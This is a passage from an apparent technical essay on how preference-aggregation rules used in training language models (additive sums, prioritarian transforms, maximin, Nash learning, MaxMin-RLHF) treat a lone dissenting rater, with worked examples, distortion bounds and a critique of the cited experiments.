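But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose the dissenter has weight $w$ and each of the nine has weight 1. A wins if $w$ is below about 2.6, C wins if it is between 2.6 and 24, and B wins if it is above 24. Harsanyi's premises are therefore compatible with all three answers. OpenAI has suggested that developers might give more weight to labellers from an affected minority, which would be like raising $w$, although it would weight labels, not utilities.

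Equal weights mean nothing until somebody fixes a common scale for the raters' utilities. Tripling all the dissenter's utilities leaves their choices between lotteries unchanged but has the same effect on the sum as tripling their weight. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi therefore established at most weighted utilitarianism. Later versions of the theorem add an anonymity axiom to get equal weights, but developers would still have to decide how large one rater's gain is compared with another's.

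### Does it matter who gets the utility?

A common objection to adding utilities is that the total ignores how they are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every annotator with one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but many people would prefer the first response.

Prioritarians think benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, so they would transform each utility before adding to give more weight to gains near the bottom. In the ten-rater example, taking square roots raises C's score to 8.9, which isn't quite enough to help the dissenter because A still scores 9. With cube roots, C scores 9.2 and wins.

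Utilitarians reply that any such transformation breaks one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose a model can either give an answer worth 0.45 to every rater, or flip a coin between an answer worth 1 to every rater and one worth 0. All ten raters prefer the coin flip because its expected utility is 0.5. A rule that adds square roots of utilities scores the certain answer at 0.67 per rater and the coin flip at 0.5, so it selects the certain answer against everyone's preference. Taking the square root of each rater's expected utility before adding avoids this, but then the overall ranking violates expected utility theory.

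Some critics accept that violation. Greaves cites the economist Peter Diamond among those who doubt that the axioms should govern an overall ranking, even if they govern individual choice. Suppose one rater wants only A and another wants only B, equally strongly. The additive rule ranks always answering A and tossing a coin between A and B equally, since both have the same total. Diamond would say that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance. Individual fair share, which the additive rule doesn't guarantee, is based on the same idea.

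Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi's utilities represent choices under risk, and that nothing in the theorem shows they also measure how well a person's life is going. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection", and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, describe Sen as finding the theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. Harsanyi replied that Sen's proposal amounted to following utilitarian policy while refusing to call it that. Greaves largely defends Harsanyi, arguing that words such as "well-being" had no settled numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is mostly about the meaning of words.

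The choice of scale still affects the dissenter. One can read the cube-root calculation either as giving priority to the worse off or as claiming that the nine's true benefit from C is 0.93 rather than 0.8, in which case an ordinary sum chooses C. Anyone who wants to add raters' utilities has to choose between these readings first.

### What pairwise labels leave out

Under the additive rule, the dissenter's best argument is that they care more than the others do, but pairwise labels show very little about how strongly raters care. If raters answer without error, raising the value each of the nine gives C from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts C's total to 9.25 and makes it the winner, but doesn't change any labels.

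Errors help somewhat, because people make more of them when they hardly care. Suppose each rater follows their own Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \sigma\big(\eta\,[u_i(y) - u_i(y')]\big),$$

where utilities lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ measures how reliably raters pick the response they value more. (Much of the literature calls this parameter β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty weight.) At $\eta = 4.6$, a rater picks their worst possible response over their best 1% of the time. If one person answered the same question many times, with independent errors, their error rate would reveal the size of their preference. In practice a rater answers once, and the label enters a pool with everyone else's.

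In the two-option case with $\eta = 4.6$, suppose the dissenter values B at 1 and A at 0, while each of the other nine raters values A at 0.048 and B at 0. The nine are so nearly indifferent that they pick A only 55% of the time, while the dissenter picks B 99% of the time. Averaged over all ten raters, each option wins 50% of the time. But B's total utility is 1 and A's is only 0.43, so adding utilities selects B, the dissenter's choice.

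If the responses are swapped, nine raters slightly prefer B and one strongly prefers A. The win rate is still 50%, but A now has the larger total utility. The win rate would also be 50% if every rater were indifferent. With one label per rater, we could not distinguish these populations even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises whenever choice probabilities are not a linear function of utility differences.

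The curve $\sigma$ flattens as preferences get stronger, so once the dissenter picks B almost every time, caring twice as much barely changes the win rate. At $\eta = 4.6$, a dissenter with a stake of 1 outweighs the other nine raters in the labels only if that stake is more than 21 times each of theirs, although the additive rule requires only nine times. Between those two thresholds, the dissenter wins on total utility but loses in the labels. The gap between the thresholds widens as raters become more reliable. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) notes that error-free comparisons contain no information about intensity.

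A lopsided win rate is easy to misread as a strong preference. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from work on kidney exchange. If people choose a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, it doesn't follow that society values treating the young patient nine times as much. To gauge how strong a preference is, developers could collect other signals, such as how long a rater takes to decide, which Halpern and colleagues mention as a possible clue.

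### How much utility can a rule lose?

Since labels don't identify the response with the largest sum, a rule that sees only labels will sometimes miss it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, a concept from voting theory. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\text{highest average utility any policy could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the policy the rule produces}},$$

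taken over all populations whose utilities lie between 0 and 1, with unlimited labels. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always maximises the sum. A distortion of 2 means that it can lose up to half of the achievable utility.

If each rater supplies one label, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. At $\eta = 4.6$ it is 2.34. The proof uses populations much like the one above, in which a small minority cares intensely about one response and a large majority mildly prefers all the others, with every win rate at 50%. With many responses available, a rule has almost no chance of guessing which one the minority loves.

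$D(\eta)$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at zero divided by its average slope from zero to the strongest possible preference. It measures how much more a unit of utility moves the win rate when it comes from a very mild preference than when it comes from the strongest one. At $\eta = 4.6$, labels can therefore undercount an intense dissenter by a factor of up to 2.34 relative to a nearly indifferent majority.

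Gölz and colleagues compare standard training with Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the reward model and looks for a policy whose responses no rival policy would beat more than half the time. The table gives their bounds with and without a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
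| Best possible rule | $D(\eta)$ | $D(\eta)$ |
| Nash learning | $D(\eta)$ | $D(\eta)$ |
| Standard training | above $D(\eta)$, at most $D(\eta)^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |

With no limit, their formulas put the distortion of standard training between about 3.1 and 5.5 at $\eta = 4.6$. With a limit, the distortion can be unbounded if the developer selects the responses for comparison in a correlated way.

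These losses can also fall on the majority, as in the construction behind the exponential bound, where standard training favours a tiny minority. Suppose 96% of raters value response R at 1, P at 0.22 and Q at 0, while the other 4% value only Q, at 1. The starting policy hardly ever produces R, so training in effect chooses between P and Q. P has five times Q's average utility, but few labels compare the two directly because almost every comparison involves R. At $\eta = 4.6$, Q beats R 4.9% of the time and P beats R 4.6% of the time. The reward model therefore scores Q above P, and training can push the policy toward an answer that 96% of raters consider worthless.

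Low distortion doesn't protect the dissenter either. In the ten-rater example, A beats both other responses, so Nash learning with no KL limit always answers A. The additive rule also recommends A, so the distortion ratio is 1, the best possible. Gölz and colleagues treat high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population, and leave fairness as an open question.

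Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups. Their method gives users different lotteries depending on which of several named, possibly overlapping groups they belong to, and reaches the bound $D(\eta)$ for every group at once. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees and comparisons simulated from those ratings, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. However, the margin of error depends on how many raters from a group appear in the data, so the guarantee is almost meaningless for a group of one. It also applies only to the group's average, so a dissenter within the group may be poorly served even when the average is good.

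### Averaging preference vectors

Another approach fits a separate model to each rater and then combines the models. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this for decisions by self-driving cars. They used 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, who chose between possible outcomes of unavoidable accidents. Their system describes each outcome by features such as the number and ages of the victims, gives each voter a preference vector of weights on those features, and then averages the vectors.

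If the length of each vector measured intensity on a common scale, averaging the vectors would be the same as adding utilities, because each utility is a weighted sum of features. But if every vector has the same length, averaging discards intensity. Pooling labels instead fits one model to everybody's choices. The table applies all three operations to the earlier case where the nine each gain 0.1 from A and the dissenter gains 1 from B.

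| Operation | What it combines | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding utilities | 0.9 for A, 1 for B | B |
| Averaging vectors of equal length | nine pointing to A, one to B | A |
| Pooling labels, no errors | 90% of labels for A | A |
| Pooling labels, $\eta = 4.6$ | 55% of labels for A | A |

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what averaging does to a minority. They assume two groups whose members all agree with one another, vectors of length 1, and truthful reports. They also assume that the difference between the two outcomes on offer is equally likely to point in any direction. Two vectors $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ then agree on a share

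$$\rho(\theta_i,\theta_j) = 1 - \frac{\text{angle between } \theta_i \text{ and } \theta_j}{180^\circ}$$

of all choices. Vectors at right angles agree half the time, and opposite vectors never agree.

The average points between the two groups' vectors. The minority wins a share of disputes equal to the average's angle from the majority's vector divided by the minority's angle from it. For a 10% minority at right angles to the majority, the average has a component of 0.9 in the majority's direction and 0.1 in the minority's. It lies $\arctan(0.1/0.9) = 6.3^\circ$ from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 6.3/90, or 7%, of disputes. The same calculation gives the following results for other angles.

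| Angle between the groups | Share of choices on which they agree | Share of disputes a 10% minority wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 83% | 9.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 7.0% |
| 135° | 25% | 3.6% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 10% share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. When the groups' vectors point in roughly opposite directions, the minority mostly shortens the average vector, which has no effect on decisions, and turns it only a little. The 135° row matches the dissenter in the earlier two-feature example, who wanted less defence of meat-eating and didn't care about clarity. In a pool of 1,000, a single person whose vector is at right angles to that of the other 999 would win about 0.06% of disputes.

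Feffer and colleagues also consider taking the median of each weight instead of the mean, but then the majority wins every dispute. The random-rater rule gives a 10% minority exactly 10% of disputes at any angle. Critics object that the rule leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. These objections matter more for a car's one irreversible decision than for a chatbot's many answers.

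## Does maximin protect the dissenter in principle?

Maximin ranks policies by how well the worst-off rater does. If $U_i(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,u_i(y)$ is rater $i$'s expected utility under policy $\pi$, the rule picks the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_i\; U_i(\pi).$$

In the ten-rater example, A gives the dissenter 0, B gives the other nine raters 0, and C gives everyone at least 0.7. Among single responses, maximin therefore picks C.

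A lottery does slightly better. When the model always answers C, the dissenter gets 0.7 and the nine get 0.8, so some probability can move from C to B. Moving a share $q$ takes $0.8q$ from each of the nine and gives the dissenter $0.3q$ more. Their payoffs are equal when $0.8 - 0.8q = 0.7 + 0.3q$, which gives $q = 1/11$. The model then answers C about 91% of the time and B about 9%, and never gives the response that nine of the ten like best. Everyone gets 8/11, or about 0.73.

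No lottery can do better than this. If the dissenter's utility gets a weight of 8/11 and the utility of the nine gets a combined weight of 3/11, the weighted average is 8/11 for B, 8/11 for C and 3/11 for A. No mixture can average more than 8/11, and the worse-off side's utility can't exceed the average. The weights also show how far maximin departs from weighting everyone equally. The nine share 3/11, so the dissenter counts for 24 times as much as any one of them, which is exactly the weight at which a weighted sum switches from C to B.

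If A and B are the only options, maximin splits evenly between them and everyone gets 0.5. One rater then has as much influence as nine raters combined, and would have as much as 999 combined.

Strong optimisation does not harm the dissenter under maximin, although it eliminates their answers in standard training. Suppose training maximises the worst-off rater's expected utility minus the usual KL penalty, from an even start. The optimal policy has the same exponential form as before, but its reward is the weighted average of the raters' utilities that leaves the two sides equally well off. The dissenter gets 0.60 at β = 1 and 0.71 at β = 0.1, and this figure approaches 0.73 as β shrinks.

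Maximin can leave ties. If an eleventh rater gets 0.2 whatever the model does, maximin ranks all policies that keep the other ten above 0.2 as equally good. One such policy answers A 70% of the time and C 30%, which leaves the dissenter at 0.21. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the lowest utility under each policy, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. Here, comparing the second-lowest utilities restores the lottery between C and B. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) credits the name "leximin" to Amartya Sen.

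### Why every rater gets a fair share

Aziz and colleagues prove that leximin, which they call the egalitarian rule, guarantees individual fair share when each rater either likes or dislikes each response. A rater's expected utility is then the probability of getting a response they like, and fair share requires this probability to be at least $1/n$ for each of the $n$ raters.

The proof compares the egalitarian rule with a lottery that picks a rater at random and gives a response that rater likes. Under this lottery, every rater gets a response they like with probability at least $1/n$. The egalitarian rule chooses the lottery that makes the lowest such probability across raters as high as possible, so it also guarantees every rater at least $1/n$.

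The guarantee describes the worst case, which occurs when no two raters like the same response. In the ten-rater example, if the dissenter accepts only B and the other nine reject it, the dissenter gets B half the time.

With graded utilities, by the same argument, each rater's expected utility is at least $1/n$ if every rater's favourite is worth 1 and nothing is worth less than 0. But a particular response can have a probability below $1/n$. In the ten-rater example, the maximin lottery gives B a probability of 1/11, just under the 1/10 that fair share would require if the dissenter accepted only B.

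The egalitarian rule ignores how many raters share the same preferences. If a second rater joins with exactly the same preferences as the first, the newcomer only repeats an entry already in leximin's sorted lists, and Aziz and colleagues point out that this never changes which of two policies comes out ahead. The nine therefore have no more influence than one of them would have alone.

Maximin helps a lone rater but can hurt a group. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 raters like only B, and the other 900 form 18 groups of 50, each of which likes only its own response. Maximin gives each of the 19 responses about 5.3%, so B gets little more than half of the 10% that unanimous fair share would guarantee. If the other 900 all liked the same response instead, B would get 50%. The protection depends on how many different opinions there are, not on how many raters hold each one.

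Aziz and colleagues think this makes sense if a club must offer every member some important training, but not if a broadcaster is dividing airtime between languages. Most disputes about how a chatbot should answer look more like the second case. (The egalitarian rule also gives some raters a reason to misreport what they like.)

### Rawls's argument and Harsanyi's objection

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls denies that a larger sum of advantages for many can outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. He imagines people choosing their society's principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position, talents or interests. If they use maximin, they must judge each society as if they were certain to be its worst-off member. They would then accept the difference principle, which requires economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as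 possible (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*).

Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment before Rawls, but his version gives each person an equal chance of occupying every position. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten raters expects 0.9 from a model that always answers A and 0.73 from the maximin lottery, so they choose A. Someone who refuses to assign probabilities and looks only at the worst case chooses the lottery. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement comes from different moral ideals, and that neither side has simply made a mistake in decision theory.

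Rawls came to rely less on worst-case reasoning. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguishes maximin as a standard of fairness from the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defends the standard without relying on the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, he later accepted that the rule alone cannot justify the difference principle against a system that protects basic liberties and guarantees an adequate minimum. Worst-case reasoning is most plausible when the alternatives risk something intolerable, and such a guarantee removes that risk. His later defence appeals to reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that this defence takes an equal division of income and wealth as its benchmark.

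Rawls compared representative social positions under a society's basic institutions, such as that of the least advantaged workers, rather than single preferences. He compared these positions by "primary goods" such as liberties and income, which everybody is presumed to want, rather than by satisfaction. Disliking one answer about meat does not put a rater in such a social position or deprive them of a primary good.

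Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, thought maximin failed even as a rule for a single person's choices. He describes a New Yorker who can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the plane might crash, maximin rules out Chicago, however small the risk and however good the job. In his moral example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug because they are worse off.

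His most general complaint is that the worst-off person gets absolute priority, so their slightest gain outweighs any loss to others. The worst-off person need not be the one who disagrees with the majority, so in the rater example the dissenter can be the one who loses. If we add an eleventh rater who values A at only 0.1, C at 0.05 and B at 0, the maximin policy answers A about 87% of the time and C about 13%. Compared with the old lottery, the new rater gains less than 0.05, while the dissenter falls from 0.73 to 0.09.

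Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't tell a doctor how to treat patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense", because the examples are easy to enlarge. A health service must also decide whether scarce resources go to the patients who would benefit most or to the sickest, and that choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked at what number of people one set of moral principles could give way to another.

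Harsanyi seems right that the number of people makes no difference, but the range of decisions maximin covers does. Suppose the ten raters face ten questions like the one about meat, and each dissents on exactly one. Maximin applied to each question separately gives everybody 0.73 on every question. A model that always follows the majority gives each rater 1 on nine questions and 0 on the tenth, an average of 0.9, so all ten would prefer it. Maximin applied to each rater's average over the ten questions would choose it too. This broader version, which is closer to what Rawls had in mind, protects only raters who are repeatedly outnumbered. If the same person dissents on all ten questions, both versions give that person 0.73.

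Even Harsanyi accepted that maximin is a useful approximation for problems such as setting income tax, partly because it needs few detailed comparisons of people's utilities. It is usually obvious who has the lowest income, but preference labels don't show which rater is worst off.

### Who is worst off?

Applying maximin means judging whether one rater is worse off than another, which requires comparable *levels* of utility. Comparable *units* are enough for a sum, since it only weighs one rater's gain against another's loss. Sen, Kevin Roberts, and d'Aspremont and Gevers developed the standard way to make this precise, by asking which changes to the utility numbers leave a rule's ranking unchanged.

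Suppose each rater's utilities change from $u_i$ to $a\,u_i + b_i$, where $a$ is positive and the same for everybody but $b_i$ can differ. Every gain and loss keeps its relative size. The total for every response is multiplied by $a$ and shifts by $\sum_i b_i$, so the additive ranking stays the same. But the maximin ranking can change, because a different rater can now have the lowest utility for a response.

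Applying the same increasing function, such as a cube root, to every rater's utilities keeps them all in the same order, so maximin picks the same single response. The additive winner can change, and in the ten-rater example cube roots switch it from A to C. Maximin over lotteries requires more than maximin over single responses. It compares expected utilities across raters, so both the constant and the unit have to match.

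Any reasonable rule for ranking lists of utilities needs some comparison between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, review a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem for such rules. If nothing is comparable between people, no rule can both treat everyone alike and prefer whatever makes everyone better off. If levels and units are both comparable and there are at least three people, three further conditions leave only leximin and rules that follow the sum except perhaps in ties. An improvement for one person at nobody's expense must count as a social improvement, the rule must not always favour inequality, and people whom a choice doesn't affect must have no influence on it. Also requiring that small changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking eliminates leximin and leaves the sum. Harsanyi makes a similar complaint with his example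 of the flight to Chicago, where a tiny probability decides everything.

Bradley–Terry data do not contain absolute reward levels. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the data determine rewards only up to an added constant. In standard training this constant is harmless because it cancels out of the optimal policy.

It stops being harmless once a developer fits separate rewards to different raters and takes the minimum. Suppose A and B are the only options. The dissenter values A at 0 and B at 1, and each of the nine values A at $1+c$ and B at $c$. The number $c$ represents how content the nine are in general. It has no effect on their labels, because A is always worth 1 more to them than B. If the model answers A with probability $p$, the nine get $p + c$ and the dissenter gets $1 - p$. Maximin makes these equal where it can, so for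 $c$ between −1 and 1

$$p = \frac{1-c}{2}.$$

| $c$ | Value of A and B to each of the nine | Maximin's probability of A | A's lead over B in the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 and −1 | 100% | 8 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 75% | 8 |
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 50% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 25% | 8 |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 0% | 8 |

All five rows produce identical comparisons, however many labels the developer collects and however many errors the raters make. But maximin goes from always answering A in the top row to always answering B in the bottom row. In the top row, the nine are badly off even with their favourite response, so maximin gives them priority. In the bottom row, they are so content that it gives priority to the dissenter instead. The additive rule picks A in every row.

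Other signals, such as response times, are of limited help. Raters tend to decide faster when they care more, so response times partly indicate how strong a preference is. But some people are quicker than others, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares times only within one annotator's work or a similarly uniform set of comparisons. Even a perfect ranking of all a rater's preferences by strength would identify the rater's utility only up to an additive constant and a choice of unit. It could show that the dissenter cares more about meat than about punctuation, but not that the dissenter is worse off than anyone else.

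### Choosing a zero point

A method that takes a minimum over separately fitted rewards, as MaxMin-RLHF does for groups of raters, depends on the constant added to each reward. If the developer doesn't choose these constants, details of the fitting determine them. For instance, a small penalty on large scores pulls each rater's average score toward zero. Fang and colleagues list two usual conventions, making the scores sum to zero or setting one chosen item's score to zero. Either works for predicting choices, but under maximin it also amounts to a claim about who is well off.

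The next table applies several conventions to the ten raters, with all three responses available.

| Convention | What it assumes | Maximin policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst response 0, best response 1 | everyone's worst is equally bad and everyone's best equally good | C 91%, B 9% |
| Average over the three responses 0 | everyone is equally well off on average | C 94%, B 6% |
| A is 0 | everyone is equally well off with A | always A |
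| B is 0 | everyone is equally well off with B | always B |
| C is 0 | everyone is equally well off with C | always C |

In the last three rows, maximin returns whichever response the developer set to zero. Whenever no lottery is better than this reference response for every rater, the reference is a maximin choice, because any other lottery leaves somebody at or below zero and the reference leaves nobody below zero. A developer who picks the starting model's usual answer as the reference may therefore end up training the model to keep giving that answer.

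The first two conventions treat the dissenter well here, but both depend on which responses are on the list. d'Aspremont and Gevers report Arrow's objection to the 0-to-1 scale, that adding an option everybody considers worst can change the winner. Arrow was criticising sums, but maximin has the same weakness. With only A and B on the list, maximin splits evenly between them. Now an abusive reply is added that everybody ranks last, which the nine value at −4 and the dissenter at −1. On the new 0-to-1 scale, B is worth 0.8 to the nine, and A is worth 0.5 to the dissenter. The nine now look fairly content with B, so A's share falls from 50% to 29%, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. If the two values for the abusive reply are swapped, A's share rises to 71%.

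A developer could ask raters for scores instead of comparisons, assuming that "four out of five" means the same to everyone. Aziz and colleagues avoid the problem by asking which responses are acceptable, which also gives raters a common zero and one. This assumes that an unacceptable answer is equally bad for every rater. That may be tolerable, but ordinary pairwise labels can't support the assumption.

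Sums need no zero point, but they do depend on each rater's scale. A Bradley–Terry fit measures each rater's preferences relative to that rater's errors, so a careful rater looks like one with strong preferences. Suppose the dissenter picks B 99% of the time, and each of the nine others picks A 62% of the time. The fitted gaps are 4.6 for the dissenter and 0.49 for each of the others, so B wins the sum by 4.6 to 4.4. If the nine picked A only 62% of the time because they were hurried, not because they were nearly indifferent, the true totals could strongly favour A.

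Maximin over lotteries is also affected by the choice of units, and by the lack of a common zero for the raters' scales. Suppose the dissenter's stake in the choice between A and B is nine times as large as anyone else's, the point at which the additive rule is indifferent. If the dissenter's scale runs from 0 for A to 9 for B, maximin chooses A 90% of the time, because a 10% chance of B gives the dissenter 0.9. If the scale runs from −8 for A to 1 for B, maximin chooses B 90% of the time. A larger stake can therefore lower or raise the dissenter's chance of getting B, depending on whether the developer describes it as a large possible gain or a large possible loss.

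### A maximin over rival policies

Papers on Nash learning from human feedback also describe their objective as a maximin, but the minimum there runs over rival policies instead of raters:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. (The Nash product rule, which multiplies raters' utilities, is a different method again.)

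Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that Nash learning approximates an older voting rule, the maximal lottery. The margin between two responses is the number of raters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A lottery chooses a response at random with set probabilities, and it is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. In the ten-rater example, A beats both B and C by a margin of 8, so a policy that answers A with probability $p$ loses to one that always answers A by $8(1-p)$ on average. Only $p = 1$ avoids the loss, so Nash learning always answers A. With 51 raters against 49, the margin is only 2, but Nash learning still always gives the majority's answer.

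This method uses only majority counts and ignores how well off anyone is, so the undetectable constant does not affect it.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider following the majority an advantage. In their example, three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red has the highest Borda score, so standard training favours it, although a majority prefers blue. The maximal lottery always picks blue, which gives the two people in the minority their last choice instead of the first choice they would get under standard training. If a first, second and third choice are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to everyone, maximin over raters would choose red two-thirds of the time and blue one-third.

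A maximal lottery mixes responses only when no single response beats all the others, as when majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red. In the three-person version of that cycle, each colour has a one-third chance of being chosen. A lone dissenter cannot create such a cycle against nine people who agree.

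## How well has maximin training protected small groups in experiments?

To apply maximin without fitting a separate reward model to every rater, a developer can sort raters into a few groups and protect the worst-off group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues tested this on language models in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), and much of the later work builds on their method or uses it as a comparison.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

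The method needs to know who made each comparison, but not which group each rater belongs to. The developer picks the number of groups, and an algorithm called expectation–maximisation finds them by alternating between two steps. It starts with one rough reward model $r_u$ per group. It then puts each rater in the group whose reward model best explains all of that rater's choices together, which means the group with the largest product

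$$\prod_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \sigma\big(r_u(x,y^+) - r_u(x,y^-)\big).$$

Next, the algorithm refits each reward model to the labels of the raters now in its group, using the usual logistic loss. It repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing. The assignment is "hard", meaning that each rater belongs entirely to one group.

Policy training then aims for

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

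In each round, the algorithm estimates how much reward each group gets from the current policy, picks the group with the least, and adjusts the policy slightly to score higher on that group's reward model. If another group then has the least reward, the next update uses that group's reward model instead.

Like maximin over single raters, this objective ignores how many people hold each view. It averages over all prompts, so it protects a group that does badly overall but not one that loses on a single question. The unknown constant in each group's rewards also affects which group looks worst off.

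### What does the impossibility theorem show?

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with a theorem about ordinary training on a single pooled reward. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be group $u$'s expected reward under policy $\pi$, minus the KL penalty. Let $\pi_u$ be the policy that would be best for that group alone, and $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ the policy that pooled training produces. The theorem says that

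$$F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the labels, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities. The other symbols are constants that describe the policy and the reward model's features. (The published proof squares an earlier bound but leaves $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ unsquared. Correcting this weakens the bound but keeps it above zero.)

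Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward. But the left-hand side compares the policy with each group's own ideal, and no single policy can match two ideals that conflict. Suppose A and B are the only options in the ten-rater example, and the policy answers A with probability $p$. The nine fall short of their ideal by $1-p$ and the dissenter by $p$. These shortfalls add to 1 under pooled training, maximin or a coin flip. Even when the compromise C is available, the maximin lottery leaves all ten raters 0.27 short. The theorem therefore shows that a policy must fall short when groups' ideals conflict, but not that maximin distributes the shortfall better.

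The bound also gives little information about small groups. The factor $1-\eta_u$ is 0.5 for half the raters, 0.9 for a tenth and 0.999 for one in a thousand, so the bound is nearly the same for a 10% minority as for a lone dissenter among a thousand raters. It applies to the majority too, with a smaller factor. Experiments are needed to show whether maximin helps a minority in practice.

### The original experiments

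The smaller of the two experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to continue film reviews. A simulated majority supplied 80% of the comparisons and always preferred the more positive review, while a simulated minority supplied the other 20% and always preferred the shorter one. A sentiment classifier and a length count produced the labels. Pooled training gave positive but long reviews, whereas maximin training gave reviews that were both positive and short.

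This is an easy test because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment, so a short, positive review gives both groups nearly everything they want. No response does that for the ten raters. Even with their best compromise, the nine lose 0.2 and the dissenter loses 0.3.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and raters whose preferences conflicted more sharply. GPT-4 played the raters, following instructions such as preferring answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could. Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model on different mixtures of these two groups. The first three columns below are their results, and the last is the average accuracy weighted by group size.

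| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 0.689 |

At 10:1, the reward model is wrong about the minority's preferences more often than it is right. Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority has already happened at 2:1, when they are still a third of the raters. A developer could easily miss this, because overall accuracy is about the same at 10:1 as at 1:1 if the test data have the same mixture of raters as the training data (last column).

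They then trained policies and asked GPT-4 to compare each one's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging once by each group's preferences. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained policy won. Where the groups differ in size, the second group is the minority.

| First group / second group | Maximin | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple / expert | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
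| Concise / thorough | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Maximin raises the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with pooled training at 10:1, and the first group loses nothing. This comparison isn't like for like, because the maximin clusters came from 60 simulated raters, 30 from each group, whereas the pooled policy learned from 10:1 data. The fairer comparison is with pooled training at 1:1, over which maximin raises the second group's win rate by only 2 to 8 points.

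Each policy answered 50 test prompts. A win rate near 50% from 50 independent judgments has a standard error of about 7 points, so gains of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. The improvement over the 10:1 policy is harder to dismiss because it appears for all three pairs of groups. But it mostly shows that balanced data with group-specific rewards work better than unbalanced data without them. It doesn't show that maximin would have protected a minority of one in eleven, because the method was never trained on data that unbalanced.

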